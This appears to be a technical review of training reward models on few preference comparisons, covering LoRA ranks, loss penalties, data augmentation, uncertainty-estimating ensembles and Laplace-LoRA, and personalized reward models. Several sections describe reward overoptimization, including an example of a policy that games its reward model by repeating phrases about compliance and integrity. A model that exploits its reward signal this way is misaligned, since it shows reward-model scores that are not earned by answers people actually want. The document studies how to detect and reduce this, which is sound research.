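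Reversing a random 25% of the 20,000 training labels made overoptimization worse for most of the reward models. With the text loss, the gold score still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random reversals may not resemble real label noise. People's mistakes and disagreements tend to concentrate on particular kinds of pairs, so a model could learn them as a pattern.

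### A rank sweep on 750 triplets

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) varied the number of trained weights on a much smaller dataset. They trained an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to place statements a person would agree with close to what that person wrote. The model compares two texts instead of scoring an answer to a prompt, so it isn't a reward model for text generation. But it also learns from preferences with a Bradley-Terry loss, using the difference between two similarities in place of the difference between two scores.

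Ordinary embeddings do poorly at this task because they depend heavily on wording. "It should be legal" and "It should be illegal" share nearly all their words, so their vectors are close together. To correct this, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write training triplets. Each triplet contains an opinion, a rewrite with the same stance in different words, and another with the opposite stance in similar words. They trained LoRA on the query and value matrices for one pass over 750 triplets, which took 46 updates.

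They then tested whether the model could predict real people's votes and ratings in 11 datasets from online deliberations. The original model was right 65.2% of the time.

| LoRA rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 63.8 |

Training at rank 64 made the model worse. Blair and colleagues conclude that higher ranks add more free parameters than 750 triplets can constrain, and that the extra capacity overwrites useful features of the pretrained model. The comparison between ranks used only one run per rank. However, accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points across five runs at rank 16, so the 4.9-point drop is probably not due to chance, unless training is much less stable at high ranks.

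The learning rate is another possible explanation. Blair and colleagues set α to three times the rank, so they used the same multiplier α/r of 3 and the same learning rate for every rank. Chen and colleagues found that, with a fixed multiplier, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank. The best rate for rank 16 would then be twice the best rate for rank 64.

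Another result in the same study supports this explanation. For comparison, Blair and colleagues trained on triplets that didn't separate stance from wording and searched again for the best settings. The best were rank 64, a learning rate ten times lower, and 2,000 triplets. Accuracy was 67.0%, better than the original model's, even though these triplets were less useful for the task. A high rank therefore isn't harmful in itself. The number of weights is also a poor explanation, because even a rank-4 adapter has ample room to memorize 750 labels.

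Blair and colleagues also kept the embedding model frozen and used participants' votes to train a small map on its vectors for each topic. Here a linear map generalized better than a nonlinear network, with 77.6% accuracy against 73.5%. The gap was wider on test triplets that set stance against wording, at 81.1% against 66.5%. The linear map needed about 50 labelled triplets per topic to beat the LoRA-tuned model, which had seen no votes, and its accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000 triplets.

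When Blair and colleagues reversed the labels on 30% of the 750 training triplets, the LoRA-tuned model's accuracy on people's votes fell by only 0.8 points, but its accuracy on triplets that set stance against wording fell from 80.0% to 64.1%. A test on ordinary comparisons can miss such damage if wording and preference usually go together in the test data.

### Early stopping and repeated prompts

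Early stopping limits the number of times a model sees each label. Yang and colleagues held back 1% of the training data and found that the loss on it levelled off during the second pass, with no improvement in the third. They therefore trained their LoRA models for two passes. They trained the fully fine-tuned model for only one because they considered it more prone to overfitting.

These runs don't test that reasoning, although it is common. The fully fine-tuned model had a different backbone, a larger dataset, a lower learning rate and 32 times as many comparisons in each update. A test would require training a model with each method on the same data and comparing the models' validation losses after each pass.

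It is also hard to decide when to stop training with little data. Holding back 1% of 8,000 comparisons gives 80 pairs for evaluation, so the standard error for accuracy is about 5 percentage points. Holding back 500 makes the estimate more precise but leaves less of a small dataset for training. Cross-validation avoids this choice by repeating the training with a different part held back each time, but it requires several runs.

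When prompts have several ranked answers, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same update and dividing their loss by the number of pairs. Without this division, a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). The held-out data should also use different prompts from the training data, because a model can do well on a new pair if it has memorized the same answers from other pairs.

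### Label smoothing and margins

Label smoothing limits the score gap by lowering the target probability for the preferred answer, to 90% in these experiments. Adding a margin tends to widen the gap. It subtracts a number m from the score gap before computing the loss, so the model has to separate the answers by m more to reach the same loss. Yang and colleagues set m for each pair from ratings in Unified-Feedback, so the loss reflects how much better one answer is rated.

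The next table shows results after training on 40,000 comparisons. The last two columns are average scores on RewardBench for two backbones, and the other columns use Gemma 2B.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench, Gemma 2B | RewardBench, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 68.2 |
| Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 62.8 |
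| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
| Text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 78.4 |

Neither margins nor label smoothing helped consistently, while ensembles of three reward models did somewhat better. Label smoothing raised Mistral's average on RewardBench by 3.9 points, but only because its reasoning score rose from 57.9% to 79.7%; its scores on safety and difficult chat questions fell. In best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with Mistral, the gold score fell quickly when the reward model was trained with label smoothing, and the results were worse than with the other methods.

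The label-smoothing results may not measure the effect of label smoothing. The formula in the paper uses the same score gap in both terms, but the gap in the second term should have the opposite sign. As written, the formula would only multiply the ordinary loss by 0.8, without any smoothing. The error is probably a misprint, but it makes the results weaker evidence against label smoothing.

Choosing a margin for each pair requires data on how strong the preference is, which many datasets lack. If a developer uses the same margin for every pair, the model has to widen its score gaps even when people are almost evenly split. That would worsen the overconfidence that single labels already encourage.

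### Penalties on scores and weights

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overconfidence to the length of the hidden states. A linear head's score is the product of the length of its weight vector, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the paper's experiments, the length of the weight vector stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers moved further apart. On unfamiliar data, the lengths of the hidden states changed, and the scores became less reliable.

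As a remedy, they add a penalty on the square of the average score in each batch. The gradient of this penalty is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer, although they give a gradient proportional to each answer's own score. They also describe the penalty as restraining extreme scores, but a pair with scores of 5 and −5 adds nothing to it. Over many random batches, the penalty instead discourages the average score of a pair from varying between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss does not limit this variation, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair.

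The penalty still improved results. After training on 51,200 comparisons labelled by a gold model, reward models with the penalty agreed best with the gold model on all four test sets, which combined familiar and unfamiliar prompts with familiar and unfamiliar sources of answers. Hong and colleagues also tried three other losses:

- A hinge loss, which stops widening a score gap once it reaches a set size, sometimes beat the ordinary loss on answers from unfamiliar models.
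- A loss that pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers further apart was consistently less accurate than the ordinary one.
- Dividing the scores by their size before computing the loss lowered performance on every test set.

Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, a public benchmark that groups pairs by difficulty. The penalty changed which pairs the model got right more than it changed the total number it got right.

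| Weight of the penalty | Hard pairs (%) | Normal pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The trade can be worthwhile if the reward model will mostly compare similar answers, as it does in best-of-n sampling. When Hong and colleagues used the penalized model in reinforcement learning, the resulting answers were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. But none of their datasets was small, so it is unclear how well the penalty would work with a few hundred comparisons.

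Other penalties act on the weights. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) uses an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up their absolute values and favors solutions where most weights are zero. Like parameter-efficient fine-tuning, this is meant to produce a simple solution, but it doesn't fix in advance which weights can change. In full fine-tuning of three backbones with 70 million to 3 billion weights, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 points on two datasets. These figures are for the penalty strength with the highest average accuracy, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

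*Would I Lie To You?* (2024) penalizes the distance between the current weights and their starting values. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty pulls a fully fine-tuned model back towards the pretrained one.

### Making more pairs from the same labels

Data augmentation tries to get more training examples out of the same human labels. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, used it to train a generative judge, which writes out its reasoning and then names the better answer. Starting from 3,000 labelled pairs, they did the following:

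1. They trained Llama 3 8B on examples of written reasoning.
2. For each labelled pair, the model wrote several judgments without access to the label.
3. They accepted the judgments that matched the label and rejected the others.
4. They graded each judgment as strong or weak, based on how confident the model had been in its wording.
5. They paired every accepted judgment with every rejected one and trained the model to prefer the accepted judgment, giving more weight to pairs with a larger difference in grade.

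If two of five judgments match the label, one human comparison produces six training pairs. The extra pairs teach the model how to reason towards a label but contain no new information about what people prefer. A wrong label also affects every pair made from it.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
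| Ordinary reward model, 3,000 pairs | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |

GFRIEND's gains over the ordinary reward model are large, but that model is a weak baseline. It scored below 50% on two of the tests, which is worse than random guessing. This suggests a problem with its training, or that the preferences in its training data conflicted with the test labels. The untrained Llama model is a better baseline for the three general tests, where GFRIEND beat it by 6 to 15 points.

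For the medical answers, the ordinary reward model's 68.0% looks more plausible, and the 15-point gain is better evidence. In an ablation study, the full method scored 83.9%, but accuracy fell to 67.9% without the sampled judgments and to 66.2% without the weighting by grade. This shows that the gain depends on combining the two.

*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates new examples by generating pairs of embedding vectors for a small reward network, which takes less computation than writing new text. Its main theorem gives conditions under which the extra pairs reduce the network's error. One condition is that the original dataset exceeds a minimum size, which depends on an unspecified constant. A developer with 300 comparisons therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether the extra pairs will help.

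### The comparison that is still missing

Researchers would have to vary both the number of comparisons and the share of weights trained in the same reward model to find out whether training fewer weights reduces overfitting. Yang and colleagues come closest. They used three dataset sizes and either froze the backbone or trained with LoRA. But they didn't fully fine-tune Gemma 2B at any of those sizes or try other LoRA ranks, and their smallest dataset is still much larger than many projects can collect.

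The other experiments varied one thing at a time. Blair and colleagues varied the rank at one dataset size, and *Alignment-Aware Decoding* varied the dataset size with one set of training settings. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the strength of preferences to learn from fewer comparisons, compared two losses and fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with both.

A useful experiment would start with a few hundred comparisons and increase the number in steps to about 40,000. At each size, it would train a head alone, LoRA at several ranks and the whole backbone, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The smaller sizes would also need several random subsets, because which 500 comparisons are used could easily affect accuracy more than the method does. Each run on a small dataset takes little compute, so the total would depend mostly on the number of runs.

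## Ensembles and Bayesian adapters for estimating reward uncertainty

A reward model trained on few comparisons will score some answers wrongly, regardless of how many of its weights are trained. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning search for high-scoring answers, so they tend to find ones the model overrates. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of each score and lower the score accordingly. Small adapters let several reward models share one backbone, so this takes fewer computing resources. In most experiments the approach reduced overoptimization, but models with the same backbone also share many of its errors.

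### Lowering uncertain scores

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general formula for best-of-n sampling:

penalized score = score − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method works if the uncertainty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values. Its score is the mean of the members' scores, and the standard deviation of those scores can serve as an estimate of uncertainty.

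| | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.86 | 1.8 |
| Answer B | 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.52 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

The mean favors B, while the penalized score and the minimum both favor A.

More comparisons reduce a reward model's own uncertainty, but they don't reduce disagreement among people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) models the two separately, using one random variable for ambiguity in people's preferences and a probability distribution over the final layer's weights for the model's uncertainty.

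The Bradley-Terry loss makes the standard deviation across ensemble members harder to interpret. The loss depends only on score differences, so one member may score every answer to a prompt 3 points higher than another does. The standard deviation is then large even though both members rank the answers identically. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt before computing the standard deviation would solve this.

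### Separate models, adapters and heads

The memory an ensemble needs depends on how many weights its members share. The figures below are for five reward models based on Llama 3 8B, with 16 bits per weight.

| Ensemble | Memory for weights | Passes through the backbone per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 80 GB | 5 |
| Five LoRA adapters at rank 8 | 16.2 GB | 5 |
| Five linear heads | 16 GB | 1 |

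*RewardUQ* (2026) covers ensembles of adapters and heads and a version of Monte Carlo dropout in a common framework. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training and measures how much repeated scores for the same input vary.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared the three designs with three Llama 7B members per ensemble. LoRA alone did not work well, unlike in the PaLM 2 experiments. They therefore fully fine-tuned a shared backbone on one set of comparisons, then trained an adapter and a head for each member on another set.

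With GPT-4 as the judge, all the ensembles beat a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling with 50 to 200 answers per prompt, separate models and LoRA adapters did best. After reinforcement learning, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 on the benchmark MT-Bench and the head ensemble 4.20. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean worked about as well as using the mean alone, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging.

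Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained three linear heads with a shared backbone of 1.3 billion weights and used the lowest of the three scores. During reinforcement learning with a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads reduced this problem about as well as three separate models did, and they needed one pass over the training data, while each separate model needed three.

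Linear heads that share a frozen backbone can disagree usefully about answers that differ in ways the training pairs didn't. Plain gradient descent changes each head only along the difference vectors of the training pairs, so the heads keep their random starting values in directions orthogonal to all of these vectors. With 500 pairs and hidden states of width 4,096, at least 3,596 directions stay random. Many thousands of varied pairs may leave none, and the heads can then end up almost identical. This applies only loosely to Ahmed and colleagues' model because they trained the backbone too.

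### Pushing LoRA adapters apart

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar, so they trained five adapters together and added a loss term to keep them different.

The term is the nuclear norm of the five A matrices stacked on top of each other, divided by the stack's Frobenius norm, and training favors a higher ratio. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure the stacked matrix's strength in different directions, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. At rank 1, each adapter contributes one row. Five identical rows give a ratio of 1, and five perpendicular rows of equal length give √5, or about 2.24.

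The term makes the adapters' weights differ, but this doesn't guarantee that their scores will differ. Random rows of 4,096 numbers are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so the term mainly keeps the adapters from becoming alike during training. It also spreads each adapter's weights more evenly over its rank, which might improve accuracy by itself.

Zhai and colleagues tested a small OPT model on summaries labelled by a gold model, and Llama 2 7B on human judgements of helpfulness.

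| Accuracy (%) | OPT, 350 million weights | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned model | 69.4 | 68.5 |
| Five LoRA adapters | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Five LoRA adapters with the diversity term | 69.7 | 72.0 |

The table compares one fully fine-tuned model with an ensemble of five LoRA models, so the gain on Llama 2 isn't evidence that LoRA overfits less. Averaging several models often improves accuracy with either training method. Isolating LoRA's effect would require testing a single LoRA model or five fully fine-tuned ones. The diversity term's effect is clearer. It adds 1 point on Llama 2 and none on OPT.

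Zhai and colleagues also report calibration error, the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and its actual accuracy. Their values are implausibly high, close to 0.5 for every model. A model that gave every pair a probability of 50% and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2. Their formula seems to group pairs by the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. This makes accuracy either 0 or 1 in nearly every group, so the figures are a poor measure of calibration.

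When Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize a summarization model against the mean score of the diverse ensemble, the gold score still fell after a while. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean eliminated this decline, averaged over four runs. Uncertainty rose gradually with the diversity term, but without it, uncertainty rose so quickly early in training that it could barely separate good answers from overoptimized ones.

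Zhai and colleagues argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model isn't enough. For each sampled answer, this penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original model. If training has halved the probability of a bad answer, the logarithm is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a bonus. They square the logarithm to prevent this. However, their uncertainty penalty can also discourage good answers that are merely unfamiliar.

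### Collecting labels where the members disagree

A penalty makes the policy avoid uncertain answers, but developers can also have those answers labelled. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, did this with three reward adapters:

1. They trained the adapters on Anthropic's human comparisons and optimized a policy against the mean score.
2. From the answers that the policy produced during training, they kept the half with the highest variance between adapters.
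3. They halved this set again, keeping the answers whose gradients best matched those from a validation set of good answers.
4. GPT-4 rated each remaining answer from 1 to 5.
5. They converted the ratings to each adapter's own scale, trained the adapters to predict them, and trained the policy further.

With Gemma 7B as the backbone, the final policy averaged 0.91 for helpfulness according to a larger reward model. Retraining the adapters on a random quarter of the answers, also rated by GPT-4, gave an average of 0.79. With Gemma 2B, the reward model's own accuracy on helpfulness was 69.3%, compared with 66.4% with random selection.

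The comparison with random selection matters because GPT-4's ratings add new information, which would probably help however the answers were chosen. Selecting answers by variance or gradients alone worked less well than using both. These results suggest spending part of the labelling budget on answers from the policy itself when a project has few preference comparisons.

### Laplace-LoRA

*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA to reduce overconfidence after fine-tuning on small datasets. The method estimates uncertainty from a single trained adapter by working out how far the LoRA weights could move without fitting the training data much worse. If weights that fit about equally well give an answer very different scores, that answer's score is uncertain.

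For a reward model, the steps are as follows:

1. Train the LoRA matrices in the usual way.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. The Fisher information matrix F, which the method computes from gradients, serves as the estimate.
3. Calculate Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ expresses a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. Σ describes how uncertain the weights are, and a direction with high curvature has low uncertainty.
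4. For a new answer, compute the gradient g of its score with respect to the LoRA weights. The variance of the score is gᵀΣg.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, gives each answer the score wx, and learns from 100 pairs whose x values differ by 1. Each pair adds p(1 − p) to F, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. If p is 0.5 for every pair and λ is 1, then F is 25 and the standard deviation of w is √(1/26), or about 0.2. The standard deviation of an answer's score is then about 0.2 when x = 1 and about 2 for an unusual answer with x = 10.

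If the model instead fits every label with a probability of 0.99, F is only about 1 and the standard deviation of w rises to 0.7. An overconfident model appropriately receives a larger uncertainty, but the result depends about as much on λ as on the data. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues choose λ using the training data alone, so they don't have to hold out scarce labels.

The full curvature matrix is too large to store, since even 6 million LoRA weights would give it 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients with respect to its outputs. This increased training memory by 1% to 5%.

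They tested the method on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. The table shows the results on a small version of WinoGrande, a test of common sense with two options per question.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 67.4 | 31.2 | 3.15 |
| Three LoRA models | 68.0 | 24.7 | 2.46 |
| Laplace on the output layer's LoRA weights | 67.4 | 22.8 | 0.98 |
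| Laplace on all LoRA weights | 67.3 | 2.1 | 0.60 |

Giving both options a probability of 50% would produce a loss of 0.69, so ordinary LoRA was far too confident even though it was right two thirds of the time. Laplace-LoRA corrected this with almost no change in accuracy. Temperature scaling provides part of the benefit with less computation. It divides all the model's raw outputs by one number, chosen here using a fifth of the training data that was held back. This gave a loss of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for Laplace-LoRA in the same setting.

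### Bayesian reward models in best-of-n sampling

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model with only 70 million weights, trained on pairs labelled by a 7-billion-weight gold model. They sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and lowered each answer's score by a multiple of that score's estimated standard deviation or variance.

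Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall when the reward model selected from very many answers. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably, and subtracting the variance may have worked slightly better with fewer answers. The penalties lowered the selected answers' scores more as the number of answers grew, which is expected if selecting from more answers favors unfamiliar ones. An ensemble of ordinary LoRA reward models also clearly outperformed a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the results further.

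They also give an example of what such penalties are meant to prevent. After long reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, a policy endlessly repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality when asked about companies that give back to the community. The reward model scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9.

### Uncertainty from the last hidden state

Estimating the uncertainty of the reward head alone is much cheaper. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use

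uncertainty = b√(hᵀM⁻¹h)

where h is the answer's last hidden state, b is a constant, and M is λI plus the sum of hhᵀ over all the training answers. Suppose λ is 1 and 99 training answers have the same hidden state, of length 1. A new answer with that hidden state has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one in a perpendicular direction has an uncertainty of b. The calculation needs no extra pass through the backbone.

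Zhang, Ton and colleagues also argue that penalizing each answer separately is too pessimistic. Suppose it is unclear whether people prefer long or short answers. Separate penalties score each answer as if people preferred the other length, which can't be true for both. The paper's method, AdvPO, instead finds the single plausible reward head under which the whole policy does worst.

GPT-4 and human judges preferred AdvPO's answers to those from a policy trained with five LoRA reward models, by 65.5% to 19% on Anthropic's dialogues and 84% to 16% on summaries. AdvPO also uses good reference answers in training, so these results don't show that LoRA ensembles are worse at estimating uncertainty. On summaries, AdvPO beat a version of itself trained without reference answers by 74% to 17%.

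### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Later tests have been less favorable to Laplace-LoRA. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of training or adjusting LoRA models, using Qwen3 language models and vision-language models. The nine include Laplace-LoRA, ensembles, BLoB, which learns a mean and a variance for each weight in A during training, and ScalaBL, which learns a distribution over only as many numbers as the LoRA rank. The tasks are mostly questions with fixed answers, such as questions about radiology images, and don't include reward modelling.

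Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning could make a model more confident without making it much more accurate. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, it raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, while the loss on test questions rose from 1.75 to 4.76.

The Bayesian methods helped most when training data were scarce. On WinoGrande, their probabilities were better calibrated than ordinary LoRA's when the training sets were small, but the difference shrank as the sets grew. In another experiment, Samplawski and colleagues started with 10 labelled plots and repeatedly added the 10 the model was least certain about. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower loss than ordinary LoRA, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly from so few examples.

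Laplace-LoRA also used far more memory than the other methods when answering questions, and its memory use grew quickly with model size. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues measured the small overhead during training, but step 4 requires gradients for every new input.

Temperature scaling was again competitive, even when Samplawski and colleagues added noise to the radiology images. But it can't replace an uncertainty penalty in best-of-n sampling, because the penalty differs between answers and can change their ranking.

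### Errors that members share

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal only the errors on which they differ. If the shared backbone associates a confident tone with quality, and the preference comparisons don't correct this, every adapter and head may overrate confident answers.

Suppose an ensemble has five reward models, and 80% of the variance in each member's errors is shared by all five while 20% is its own. Averaging their scores leaves 84% of the error variance (80% + 20%/5), and the spread between members reflects only the 20% that isn't shared. The formula that Yang, Robeyns and colleagues use to combine Laplace-LoRA with ensembles treats the members as independent. For five similar members, it reduces the standard deviation to 45% of a single member's, but the correct figure in this example is 92%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles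 mitigate reward hacking, but the size of the benefit depends on how much error the members share.

Early experiments supported this concern. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of language reward models and used its uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that this worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

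*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this explanation by comparing ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the answers selected by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's ordinary answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other ensemble. Separate pretraining was also consistently better in reinforcement learning, but it didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some failures.

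Ahmed and colleagues reply that Gleave and Irving tested summarization, and that more varied, open-ended questions leave a model with more uncertainty for an ensemble to detect. Results from Sun, Guo and colleagues also suggest that disagreement can help choose which examples to label, although they combined disagreement with gradients and used answers from the policy.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues defend sharing a backbone by arguing that its features are general and most of the uncertainty lies in the reward head. The Gemma 2B experiments in the previous section are evidence against this. Even with 400,000 comparisons, a head on a frozen backbone was 8 points less accurate than LoRA on familiar kinds of prompts. If training has to change the features, the features also depend on the comparisons, and an estimate based on the head alone leaves out the uncertainty in the features.

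The objection also applies to fully fine-tuned ensembles, since copies of one pretrained model start with the same errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' best-of-n results suggest that LoRA adapters perform almost as well as such copies. Developers who want more varied errors could train one adapter on each of several different pretrained models. At 4 bits per weight, three models with 8 billion weights each would take about 12 gigabytes, less than one of them takes at 16 bits. However, their pretraining texts would probably overlap, so they might still share some errors.

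## Reward models for individual people with few comparisons each

A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everyone, even though people disagree about which answers are better. Developers usually merge people's labels before training, by majority vote or by combining rankings, as *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single model trained on both users' preferences gives the two styles about the same score, which suits neither user.

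Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more data than most people will supply. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and one person may label only 5 or 50. Most methods therefore learn most of the reward model from many people and fit only a small part to each person. This works well on simulated users, but in a careful recent test the part fitted to each person didn't improve predictions of real people's choices.

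### A LoRA matrix that everyone shares

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, train one up-projection B for all users and a separate down-projection Aᵢ for each user i:

Wᵢ = W + (α/r)BAᵢ

Aᵢ determines which features of the input matter to person i, and B determines how the layer's output can change in response. Only person i's comparisons train Aᵢ, but everyone's help to train B.

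They adapted the query and key matrices at rank 32. For Llama 3 8B, this gives the following counts, leaving out the reward head.

| LoRA weights | Separate adapters | Shared B |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all users | 0 | 5.2 million |
| Added by each user | 13.6 million | 8.4 million |
| Total for 5 users | 68 million | 47 million |
| Total for 1,000 users | 13.6 billion | 8.4 billion |

Sharing B across users reduces the number of weights per user by only 38%, to 8.4 million. Those weights could still memorize any realistic number of labels from one person, so sharing B doesn't reduce capacity enough to prevent overfitting.

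Sharing A would leave only 5.2 million weights per user. Earlier studies favored sharing A because the A matrices for different tasks are more alike than the B matrices. Liu and colleagues tried both, and sharing B was more accurate for every labeller on both backbones.

### What the theory guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward a person loses when a policy learns from the estimated reward model. Up to a constant, the bound is the square root of a sum of four terms:

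- the error in estimating B, which shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows
- the error in estimating Aᵢ, which shrinks only with that person's own comparisons
- the part of all users' preferences that a shared rank-r update can't represent
- the distance between person i's true update and the best shared approximation to it

More comparisons per person don't reduce the last two terms. The proof assumes that the true reward functions have the same form as the model, that the weights are bounded, and that scores change smoothly with the weights. It also assumes enough data that differences between reward functions in the sample reflect their real differences, which is doubtful with 10 comparisons. The policy also has to maximize reward under the least favorable plausible reward function.

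For N users, a d₁ × d₂ matrix and rank r, the number of comparisons each user needs grows with r(d₁/N + d₂), instead of d₁d₂ for full fine-tuning. With five users, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 32, these expressions equal about 157,000 and 16.8 million. The value for separate LoRA adapters is about 262,000, and the first expression would fall only to half of that even with an unlimited number of users. These values describe how the requirement scales, not how many comparisons a person must label. Liu and colleagues also state that the requirement grows as 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward, but the square root in their bound implies 1/ε².

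Liu and colleagues tested their method on people with plenty of data, the five most active labellers from a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 comparisons each. The best version of their method scored 74.7% with Llama 3 8B, against 73.3% for the strongest earlier method, which shares the lower 70% of the layers and trains the rest for each person. With GPT-J 6B, the scores were 66.9% and 66.1%. These small gains are uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points and a different one of the three versions scored highest on each model. Both of those versions first trained one LoRA adapter on everyone's data and then personalized it.

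### User vectors and basis reward functions

Other methods, including the soft prompts for individual users mentioned earlier, represent each person by a short vector. Two of these methods, VPL and PAL, use a frozen model's embeddings of the answers. VPL trains an encoder that turns a person's comparisons into a vector, and a reward network takes this vector and the answer's embedding as input. PAL gives each person an "ideal point", a mixture of a few prototypes, and ranks answers by how close they are to that point.

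*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler design. It trains several basis reward functions on everyone's comparisons, each a linear head on a frozen reward model, and scores an answer for each person with a weighted average of the functions' outputs. Suppose one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, and answer B scores 0 and 1. For a person who weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.2, A gets 1.6 and B gets 0.2. For someone with the opposite weights, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.8. The real functions have no such labels, and what they measure is learned in training. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only the weights are fitted.

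The next table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data. "One model" is a linear head trained on everyone's comparisons.

| Dataset | Comparisons per new user | One model (%) | VPL (%) | PAL (%) | LoRe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

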